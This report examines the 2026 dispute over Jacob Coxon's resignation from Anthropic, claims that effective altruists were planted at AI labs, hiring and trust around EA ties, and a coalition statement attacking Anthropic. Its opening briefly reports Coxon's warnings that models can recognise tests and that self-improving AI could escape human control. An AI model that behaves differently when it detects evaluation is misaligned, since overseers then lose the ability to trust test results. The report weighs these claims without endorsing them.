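Coxon's opinions in 2021 have no effect on whether his warnings are true. The chance that self-improving AI will escape human control depends on the technology and on how companies handle it. One of his more specific claims is that models can recognise tests, which any lab can investigate. Coxon also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Anthropic partly confirmed this in its prospectus a month later, when it acknowledged such fears among its own people, though the prospectus does not establish Coxon's date.

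The critics do have a point, though, about how much his resignation adds to what people already knew. A resignation is informative to the extent that it is more likely if something is wrong than if nothing is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks the labs are equally likely to be reckless or careful.

- An employee with no earlier worries might resign in alarm 10% of the time at a reckless lab and 1% of the time at a careful one. Seeing that resignation should raise the observer's estimate of recklessness from 50% to about 91%.
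- An employee who was already worried might do so 30% of the time at a reckless lab and 15% at a careful one. The estimate rises only to about 67%.
- An employee whom an outside group sent to cause a scandal would resign at either kind of lab with equal likelihood. The estimate stays at 50%.

If Coxon was already alarmed when he arrived, the public should have learned less from his resignation than the story of a sudden awakening implied, but it should still have learned something. The resignation would have no value as evidence only if he had been planted, so it matters whether there is evidence of that and not just of earlier worry.

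Coxon worked at the labs for about three years before he quit, so his earlier beliefs alone cannot explain why he left in September 2026. He said that the models and the competition had changed. Goertzel would say that Coxon had waited until the public was listening, as it was after the July incident. Both explanations fit the date. Giving up shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but a devoted member of a movement might do the same.

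Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which fits poorly with the idea that he was on a mission to damage the company. Someone on such a mission would have had good reason to allege a scandal, or at least to avoid clearing the company of one. His character also matters less because of what he said. If he had accused colleagues of hiding test results, the case would have depended on whether people believed him. He mostly argued that a race makes companies careless, and that argument would be just as strong or weak if an outsider made it.

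The critics' reason for discounting Coxon also applies to far more people. Hubinger, who agreed with him, had worked at MIRI before Anthropic, so a critic could dismiss him too. Many people study the dangers of AI because they already worried about them, much as many cancer researchers chose their field because they feared the disease. If the public ignored everyone who had worried about AI beforehand, it would have to rely largely on people who joined the labs without any such worries. Many of those people own shares whose value depends on reassuring investors. Goertzel, who wants to build AGI himself, also has an interest in the argument.

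### Disclosure and publicity

Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller disclosure when he moved to Anthropic, so nobody could later present his background as a discovery. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, before starting a job helping to design Claude's character, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which gave his reasons for the move and his opinions about safety-minded people working at AI companies. He had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff but said he spoke only for himself.

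A paragraph of this kind in Coxon's posts would not have affected whether his warning was true. Readers could have decided for themselves how much to discount it for his earlier beliefs, and critics would have had less to expose. The warning might also have spread less, since a long-held worry makes a duller story. But the comparison with Carlsmith is somewhat unfair to Coxon. Carlsmith was leaving a senior post at the movement's main funder, while Coxon had, at most, received about $20,000 from its donors four years earlier, which few people would think to mention when they resign.

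Coxon also had no obvious reason to hide the scholarship from Anthropic. The company had hired Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, so an old scholarship from the same donors could hardly have counted against him there. He did not conceal his plans either. Goertzel himself reports that Coxon told Time magazine he admired Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and hoped to do similar work informing the public.

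The allegation about DEY. is more serious than the one about the scholarship, because it concerns a denial Coxon made in 2026 rather than a grant from 2022. If he already had a publicist when he said he had no outside help, he misled people about the campaign they were watching. But someone whose posts have drawn 100 million views in a day or so needs help with the calls, and Coxon could have hired the firm, or accepted its help, after making a truthful denial. Only the claim about Soares implies that someone knew of the resignation beforehand, and it rests on one unnamed source.

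Even advance knowledge would mean little by itself. People who plan to resign publicly often tell friends and ask for advice about the press, and advocates who learned the date would naturally arrange to be available. That would be coordination, and Coxon should have admitted it if asked, but he could still have decided to resign entirely on his own.

### What would show that he was planted

Acting on 80,000 Hours' public advice does not make someone the charity's agent. An instruction, unlike published advice, is addressed to a particular person, and disobeying it usually has consequences. To show that Coxon was planted, critics would need evidence that he received such an instruction before he resigned.

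Strong evidence that Coxon was planted would include messages asking him to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, a payment that depended on his getting or leaving a job, reports he sent to an outside group while he worked at the labs, or a draft of his posts written by someone else. A former colleague or organiser might also testify to an arrangement. Coxon's employers could look for some of this by searching their own systems, as OpenAI did when it investigated Aschenbrenner. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly accused Coxon of working for anyone else.

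Coxon's conduct also fits the supposed instructions badly. The advice was to join the labs and improve them from within, but he held a job with little obvious influence on safety policy, left Anthropic after four months, and told other staff to rethink their own work. If they had all left in response, the labs would have lost the people 80,000 Hours had encouraged to join. An outside group could have changed its strategy and ordered him to leave, but effective altruists had been arguing openly since at least 2025 about whether anyone should work at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they were following a single set of orders.

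The claim about Soares would be the easiest part of the accusation to test, because DEY. would know when it first heard from Coxon, when it booked Soares's interviews and who paid for the work.

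## What is documented about hiring

Managers who suspected safety staff of working for an outside movement could stop hiring people with ties to effective altruism (EA) without announcing it, and rejected applicants would probably never learn the reason. The number of public complaints is therefore weak evidence of how common this is. It is more useful to know who is making each claim and how they would know.

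### Evidence of exclusion, by strength

The table gives the closest example of each kind of evidence, from the strongest kind to the weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Closest example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened departing employees' shares | Pressure on critics, whatever they believed |
| Sworn testimony | Satya Nadella on choosing OpenAI's directors in 2023 | A preference for experienced executives on the board |
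| Named first-hand account | Leopold Aschenbrenner on his dismissal | Questions about loyalty, with none listed about EA |
| Anonymous account | Staff at a US government agency reportedly threatening to resign over Paul Christiano | Hostility to EA ties, but outside the labs |
| Outsider's claim | The writer Justin Murphy on Sam Altman | A preference for people who agreed with Altman |

None of these examples shows OpenAI refusing or removing someone because of an EA tie, and none involves Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Such cases could still have happened at any of the four companies without becoming public, because labs reject most applicants and seldom explain why, and people who hope to work in the industry have good reason not to complain publicly.

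In a December 2023 Free Press article about effective accelerationism (e/acc), Murphy, a self-described accelerationist, said that Altman "was pretty aggressive with filtering out people who were not aligned with him". The article does not say that Murphy had worked at OpenAI, and he did not explain whom Altman had filtered out, or how. He did not mention EA in the quote. People "not aligned" with Altman could include effective altruists, but could equally include anyone who disliked the deal with Microsoft or had clashed with him over management.

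An unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit during the November 2023 crisis had an e/acc outlook. If that were true, OpenAI would have had few effective altruists left to exclude. But the letter threatening to quit is poor evidence of what its signers thought about the pace of AI, since Ilya Sutskever signed it and many of the others had money at stake.

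Ben Goertzel's remark about not hiring Jacob Coxon because he was a "doomer" remains the frankest statement by an AI developer. Goertzel doesn't run a leading lab, and he was objecting to a belief rather than a link to effective altruism. But other employers could think the same without publishing it.

### Hires that continued

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 and Joe Carlsmith that November, although both had held senior posts at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's move is better documented because he explained it at length. His views were already public, since he had published reports on the dangers of advanced AI while at Open Philanthropy.

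Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit probability that technology like that of his new employer, Anthropic, would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic had "a serious chance" of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. His hiring suggests that Anthropic did not reject people for sharing the movement's fears about AI.

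Carlsmith and Anthropic also agreed on what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes about his own work there, such as the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still restrain him, and said he would treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He was still at Anthropic after his former employer became Coefficient Giving, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research group Forethought.

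Carlsmith had spent years writing about the ethics of powerful AI and was a natural choice for work on Claude's character. His appointment is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic treats a young engineer who runs an EA student group, and no evidence of how its competitors would have treated him.

He does offer a reason why labs other than Anthropic might employ fewer effective altruists without refusing any. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety. He also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was hiring too much of the safety community's talent, which could make people think alike, discourage them from criticising the company and leave the field too dependent on one employer. He joined despite this concern. If many people with EA ties make the same choice, few will work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even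 if recruiters there would welcome them.

OpenAI kept recruiting for safety work after the departures of 2024. Within weeks of the end of the Superalignment team, it was advertising for alignment researchers and for people to protect its models from theft. These listings are weaker evidence than hires would be, and they don't show how the company treated applicants with EA ties. But a company that wanted to keep out everyone worried about dangerous AI would have had little reason to advertise jobs that attract them.

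### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic examines applicants' motives directly. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions differed because the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

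Mills relied largely on anonymous sources, including the applicant, who feared losing future job opportunities. But people on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, described similar questions in 2025. Two former employees said that the question about shares had not always been part of the process, while Daniela Amodei said in a video posted around 2024 that Anthropic had held culture interviews "since day one". Both could be right if the company added the question to an older interview.

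Greed seems to be the main worry. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons as Anthropic's value rose sharply. This concern should favour applicants who care more about safety than money, which would include many effective altruists. Before he started, Carlsmith had in effect addressed it by writing that he wanted to live in a way that would leave him comfortable if his shares in the company lost their value. But applicants with no interest in effective altruism could say the same, out of religious conviction or because they already had enough money.

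Honest applicants may do worse than well-prepared ones. One writer on Blind admitted that they would not be happy if the shares became worthless and said they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that this made financial sense if it raised a candidate's salary by $200,000. The interview is a weak test of sincerity because an applicant who knows the question in advance can rehearse an unselfish answer.

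Critics who think Anthropic is an EA organisation could see the interview as a way to choose believers. It does select for people who accept the company's stated mission, and Anthropic writes on its careers page that "the mission is what we're all here for". But the hypothetical question is whether the employee would accept Anthropic's own decision to give up a fortune, not whether they would put an outside group's wishes above their employer's. An applicant who planned to leak documents or resign in protest could still answer it well.

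The question is also hypothetical because few employees have had to find out how they would feel about losing everything for the sake of safety. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and limited access to Mythos, its strongest cybersecurity model, but Mills noted that neither decision had clearly cost it revenue overall. Its Claude app reached first place in the American app store rankings after the dispute with the Pentagon.

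### The campaign to stop sending people to OpenAI

Some of the pressure to keep effective altruists out of OpenAI came from the safety community. In the summer of 2024, the LessWrong forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* called on the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising the company's vacancies. It cited the broken promise of computing power, the exit agreements, Helen Toner's account of Altman's dishonesty with the board, and several former employees' loss of confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety.

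The writer accepted that some people might reasonably work at OpenAI if they had a plan for dealing with its culture and could keep sight of their own goals, but thought this took skill and inside knowledge that a public job board could not supply. The writer also thought that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt, and that the departure of two waves of safety researchers suggested someone joining from outside could do little to improve it. The case against advertising jobs at Anthropic seemed less clear to the writer.

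The head of the job board replied that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and that they no longer trusted it to put existential safety first. They kept the listings because the board was meant to help people find useful jobs, not to endorse employers. After the revelations that spring, 80,000 Hours had limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. Before that, it had also advertised less closely related roles, and as late as February 2024 it said that a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers.

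The argument for the security jobs was that even if OpenAI was reckless, the world was better off if competitors and foreign governments could not steal its models. The head of the job board also thought it was worthwhile to have good people in safety research, even if they had little political power in the company. The writer of the post found the security argument "somewhat plausible" but preferred to apply pressure by removing all the listings, and thought OpenAI should find its own security staff.

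Much of the discussion was about whether the safety jobs were genuine. OpenAI used the word "alignment" for work that also made its products easier to sell, so an outsider reading a job advertisement could not easily tell research on catastrophic risk from product development. One critic was about 55% confident that a typical "safety" role at OpenAI had much to do with existential safety, and only about 25% confident that it would do more good than harm. Another participant replied that 55% was too low for jobs whose descriptions focused on such risks, and pointed to recent OpenAI papers as obvious attempts at safety research. This participant also thought that people who took those jobs had mostly not ended up doing other work against their will.

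In a public forum dispute over a proposal to send fewer people to OpenAI, one commenter put the chance that the company offered a genuine safety role near zero, and said the most an employee could hope for was to give marginal support to "a safety-based coup (which has already been attempted, and failed)". The commenter later softened their view of OpenAI's research, accepting that it might be useful to others. Another participant said that 80,000 Hours should definitely not send people into organisations as secret agents. One person's remark on a public forum is not evidence of a plan, though the coup comment would have interested anyone who suspected safety staff of serving the effective altruism movement.

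The campaign achieved little. 80,000 Hours reworded its disclaimers to avoid implying that it endorsed the companies, but it kept listing jobs at OpenAI. In October 2024 someone asked in another post what more OpenAI would have to do before the charity stopped advertising its vacancies. The effect on applications is unknown. Some participants doubted that a job board mattered much to people qualified for safety research at OpenAI, since they would already know about the company and its troubles. Even so, the public argument could have discouraged some of those people from applying.

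### "EA-adjacent", and why the numbers could mislead

People who share the movement's ideas, friends or employers but do not consider themselves members often call themselves "EA-adjacent". The term is accurate for many of them, and it also lets job applicants play down an association without hiding it completely. Anyone applying to Anthropic after March 2025 could read that its president had called "effective altruism" "a bit of an outdated term", so leaving the phrase off an application would have been prudent, whether or not the company objected to it. OpenAI had treated the effective altruist label as something to deny even before the 2023 crisis.

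This makes the count of openly EA employees a poor measure of discrimination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 effective altruists apply to a lab in one year. All of them mention the movement, and the lab hires 10%. A few years later it hires only four people who mention it. At least three explanations would produce the same fall:

| Explanation | EA applicants | Applicants who mention EA | Share hired | Hires who mention EA | All EA hires |
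|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| The lab refuses some for their ties | 100 | 100 | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| Fewer effective altruists apply | 40 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Applicants drop the label | 100 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 10 |

In every case, someone outside the lab would see openly EA hires fall from ten to four. The lab has treated applicants unfairly only in the case of refusal. If applicants have dropped the label, the lab employs as many effective altruists as before. The causes could also combine. If 80 people applied, 50 of them mentioned EA and the lab hired 8% of each group, it would again have four openly EA hires.

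When the numbers are small, hiring can also fall by chance. If 100 people apply and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a job, the lab will hire ten on average, but six or fewer about 12% of the time. A fall from ten to six could therefore be luck. The lab would hire four or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a fall to four would be better grounds for suspicion, but only if the observer knew that the number and quality of applicants had not changed.

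To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many people with EA ties applied and how often the lab hired them compared with similarly qualified people without such ties. The researcher would have to ask about each kind of tie separately, such as past jobs, grants and family links, because people may have stopped calling themselves effective altruists. The lab's recruiters could assemble much of this from their records. A survey of the safety community could supply some of it, though people who had quietly left the field would be hard to reach.

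The explanations are also connected. Applicants who drop the label because they expect suspicion are affected by it even if no recruiter has turned anyone down. If they apply to Anthropic instead of OpenAI for the same reason, OpenAI's staff will change without any decision by OpenAI. But people could also avoid the label because of FTX, or avoid OpenAI because they disliked how it treated its safety team, and neither choice would be evidence that a lab distrusted effective altruists.

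### Two government appointments

The clearest reports of people objecting to someone's EA ties, or to a past job at an AI lab, concern the US AI Safety Institute, a small government office that tests advanced models. The Biden administration established it in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

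In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and advised Open Philanthropy. The article said the staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. It also said that he had been rushed through the hiring process and that the choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

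VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and did not say whether they worked at NIST. The objections concerned both Christiano's beliefs and how the department had chosen him. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since the agency was used to careful measurement and was now supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks.

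The department appointed Christiano anyway. As reposted on the movement's forum, the announcement of the institute's new leaders, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, listed his research on training models with human feedback among his qualifications. Ars Technica looked for public signs that NIST staff might resign over the appointment and found none. The department does not comment on staffing, so some could have left quietly. The episode is good evidence that an EA tie could cause controversy in early 2024, but it is evidence against such a tie being enough to keep a well-qualified person from getting a job.

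Two years later, under a different administration, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was about to become director of the same office. In April 2026, the Commerce Department instead chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official gave no reason beyond a decision to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining.

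News organisations have given a more specific reason for Burns's departure. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to the company, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. An Associated Press report, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says simply that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

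Accounts differ on whether Burns had actually started, and the Commerce Department has not confirmed the reason, though it is plausible. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in April the company was fighting the government in two courts. It is odd that the White House noticed a candidate's previous employer so late, but a political decision to overrule the department would explain the timing.

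None of these reports says that officials objected to effective altruism. A former Anthropic employee may have no tie to the movement, and the administration had a separate quarrel with the company. If the reports are right, Burns lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic. His case is better evidence of hostility to Anthropic than to effective altruism. However, the defence secretary had by then invoked effective altruism in attacking the company, and an official might not have distinguished the two.

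*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Fall left in July. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed. Whatever the reason for removing Burns, the government was short of experienced leaders for its AI testing at a time when most people with the relevant experience had gained it at a lab.

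### What the law allows

Whether a lab may refuse to hire someone for being an effective altruist depends on whether the law treats effective altruism as a protected belief. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from rejecting an applicant because of religion. Federal rules extend this to moral or ethical beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious views, but the agency that enforces the law does not count social, political or economic philosophies as religious. An effective altruist would probably struggle to qualify, particularly if the belief at issue was a forecast about AI.

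California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has a similar rule for employers with at least five staff. It protects beliefs that have a place in a person's life parallel to that of a recognised religion. In 2002 a California appeals court held that a man's veganism did not qualify, after a prospective employer withdrew a job offer because he refused a vaccine grown in chicken embryos. The court accepted that his convictions were sincere, but saw them as a moral and secular philosophy, not a religious creed. The ruling is a discouraging precedent for effective altruists, whose movement also draws its moral conclusions without reference to religion.

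Another possible argument comes from California's labour code, which forbids employers to adopt policies that control their employees' political activities or affiliations. The state's supreme court has read "political" to include campaigning for causes outside party politics, so someone who lost a job for supporting an AI safety bill might have a claim. A claim over a commitment to cost-effective charity would be harder to make.

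British law is more favourable, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Equality Act 2010 protects "any religious or philosophical belief", and the protection covers job applicants. Since a 2009 case about an employee's convictions on climate change, tribunals have required that a belief:

- be sincerely held;
- be a belief and not merely an opinion based on the information now available;
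- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's rights.

In 2020 an employment tribunal accepted that ethical veganism met these conditions. The belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, and so people should give where they can do the most good, might well meet them too. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction looks much more like an opinion based on current information, and a tribunal might refuse to protect it separately. An applicant could therefore have a stronger case based on beliefs about charitable giving than on beliefs about AI, although a lab would be far more likely to care about the latter.

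Even where the law protects an applicant's beliefs, the applicant needs some evidence that those beliefs affected the hiring decision. A lab may also lawfully reject people for reasons unrelated to belief, such as an undisclosed second employer or an unwillingness to keep secrets. A lab worried about divided loyalties could ask every applicant whether anyone else is paying them or has a claim on their work. This would address the main conduct alleged in claims about planted employees without asking applicants whether they are effective altruists.

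## What is documented about trust

A lab can hire people with ties to effective altruism (EA) and still distrust them. Staff and former allies can also lose trust in a lab. The evidence is uneven. A few people have described what it is like inside the labs, more than a thousand people have signed a statement against Anthropic, and thousands of Americans have answered surveys about EA.

### Managers and safety staff

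The first-hand accounts that named staff gave in 2025 are mostly about what they feel free to say. Joshua Achiam thought he might be risking his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas that October. A few weeks later, Carlsmith disclosed that Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. Each account is good evidence of what one person feared or accepted, but neither man blamed EA. Achiam was contradicting his employer over a lawsuit and a state bill, and Anthropic could reasonably require this approval from any employee who knows how it trains its models.

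In 2025, an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist joined a forum argument about EA and Daniela Amodei's remarks to Wired. The employee was wary of journalists, which helps explain why staff might avoid discussing EA in public but doesn't suggest that managers held the label against anyone.

The largest group of staff to withhold their names signed the July 2026 letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. In a 28 July copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) are anonymous. The list doesn't include their reasons. Some may have feared their managers or worried about a future employer, online abuse or a visa. Fear of top leaders is a weak explanation at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer all signed. A much higher rate of anonymity at companies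 whose leaders did not sign would be better evidence of fear than the total.

The letter had 533 signatures from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Hundreds of staff and some of their most senior managers publicly agreed on this question, which fits poorly with the idea that managers saw concern about AI as disloyalty. But this is only one letter, and it asked the government to act, so people could sign it without criticising their own company.

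Nolan reported in Fortune in November 2026 that, according to three former employees and two people familiar with the company, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. They worried that people who cared about safety were losing influence, not that such people had too much. Anthropic had about 50 staff in the summer of 2022 and more than 5,000 by November 2026, so the 2022 staff could have made up at most about 1% of the company by then. Five sources can't show how common the concern is, but growth on that scale makes it plausible.

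Axios reported that management had doubts about newer employees. These doubts seem to have been about money rather than EA. They are nearly the opposite of the questions that OpenAI's lawyer asked Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, by his account.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, October 2026) is a longer first-hand account of a junior job at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. Vendrov was choosing between Anthropic and a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov wrote that, in retrospect, this was when he decided to join. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so.

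The pledge fits the movement's habit of giving, and a new recruit might have felt some pressure to agree. But the account covers eight months that ended before the OpenAI crisis, so it can't show how Anthropic has treated anyone since. Vendrov wrote from memory, gave the gist of conversations, changed some personal details and warned that he was not describing "what Anthropic is like".

He also said he favoured emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them did not breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Other former staff presumably make similar choices, so published memories would include more about conversations and less about research decisions. A critic on the movement's main forum, citing former employees, has accused Anthropic of putting hidden non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropping them only after the outcry over OpenAI's. If that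 is right, early leavers had a further reason to say little. Like OpenAI's terms, the clauses would have restrained critics of every kind.

### The break between the safety community and Anthropic

For most of its first five years, Anthropic counted people who worked on AI safety among its closest allies. Some of them recommended it to engineers, and donors close to the movement paid for its early growth. Nolan reported that several prominent figures broke with the company in the months before it went public and now see it as a threat.

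Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His organisation had supported the July letter that Dario Amodei signed. Adler is well placed to know what people in the field think, but he gave no number, and people tend to know others who agree with them. The researchers he described could also believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. They might consider it the most dangerous only because they think it is in the lead and would therefore be the first able to build a catastrophically dangerous system.

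Some of the distrust is older. According to the same forum critic, two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier. Some employees later said that the company had never explicitly committed to not pushing the frontier. Amodei may have been vague, the investors may have heard what they hoped to hear, or he may have changed his mind. Any of these would give people a reason to want the company's promises in writing.

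In February 2026 Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy and dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the main bill already before Congress and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

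Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company". He credited it with bold stands and a safety culture that was relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think the dangers of AI are serious but that the company's methods can handle them, while it and everybody else look grim to people who think the dangers go well beyond those methods. People who agree about the company's conduct could therefore still disagree about whether to trust it.

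### The statement of 18 November 2026

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the three charges that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, set out alongside it:

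- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is the easiest to establish because it concerns a published policy. The third needs more qualification. Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 in 2025 when no other major AI company did, though supporting one bill doesn't rule out weakening others. The first charge describes a real tension that Anthropic's founders have always accepted. They think if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier. The critics don't think this justifies joining the race.

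Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued the point at more length the next day, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He was not sure whether it could be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely, but he was sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". He complained that Anthropic's leaders do not act as their stated beliefs require. He cited a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned instead to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once.

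Some of the signatories had little in common. They included Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos", also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models. Other signatories were the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, three winners of the Fields Medal and a former prime minister of Nepal. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The coalition had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

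The signatories come from many groups, which shows that hostility to Anthropic extends far beyond one faction. It also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of opinion in the safety community. Many signatories work on copyright, law or pure mathematics, and some run companies that compete with Anthropic or would be hurt by the rules it favours. People who want AI built faster and people who want it stopped can both sign a text that accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy. The website first displayed roughly 90 people, including a former OpenAI researcher, but it identifies none of them as a current or former Anthropic employee.

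The statement does not mention EA, but its last sentence condemns Anthropic's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good", which many readers would take as a reference to EA reasoning. Émile Torres, a signatory who has attacked the movement at length, would presumably read it that way. But Geoffrey Irving, who has close financial ties to the movement, also signed. He co-founded Resolution, which received one of Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants.

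The Center for AI Safety was not entirely consistent about its part in the campaign. On the day, its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, the Center wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The contact addresses on the statement's website were the Center's from the start, so anyone could have worked this out, but "joined" made the campaign sound more spontaneous than it was.

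### The share sale and Anthropic's answer

On 19 November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to them. In New York that day, Daniela Amodei joked from the Nasdaq stage that Anthropic was an unusual company that many people had called weird, and stressed its "safety-first" culture. Anthropic's initial share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Losing the confidence of prominent safety advocates had not stopped it from raising money, but may still make recruitment harder.

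An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune, in a report published on 28 November, that the company had tried to show an AI developer could be careful and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson said it remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. This responds to the general accusation that Anthropic had abandoned its founding purpose, but does not address the dropped commitments to pause or the lobbying.

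Critics also doubted that Anthropic's structure would protect that purpose. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported their view that public ownership would test Anthropic's promise to put safety before commercial success. A former Anthropic employee told The Verge that they did not believe the Long-Term Benefit Trust "has any meaningful power", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*. This is an insider's opinion, but it comes from one unnamed person. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said that the trust and the founders together hold the power, so the public must decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests.

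### The complaint that effective altruism is too close to the labs

Politicians accuse the effective altruism movement of trying to stop AI, while some critics of the AI companies say it is unable to. On the day of the share sale, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should lead the opposition instead.

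The best evidence for the first half of the complaint is financial. Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that dozens and perhaps hundreds of their colleagues have almost certainly done so too, and predicts that EA will have an outsized influence on where the donations go. Shultz cites a New York Times writer who spoke to dozens of employees and found that, when they discussed the share sale, the most common topic was how to divide the stock in their charitable accounts. This worsens the conflict of interest that effective altruists had already raised on their own forum.

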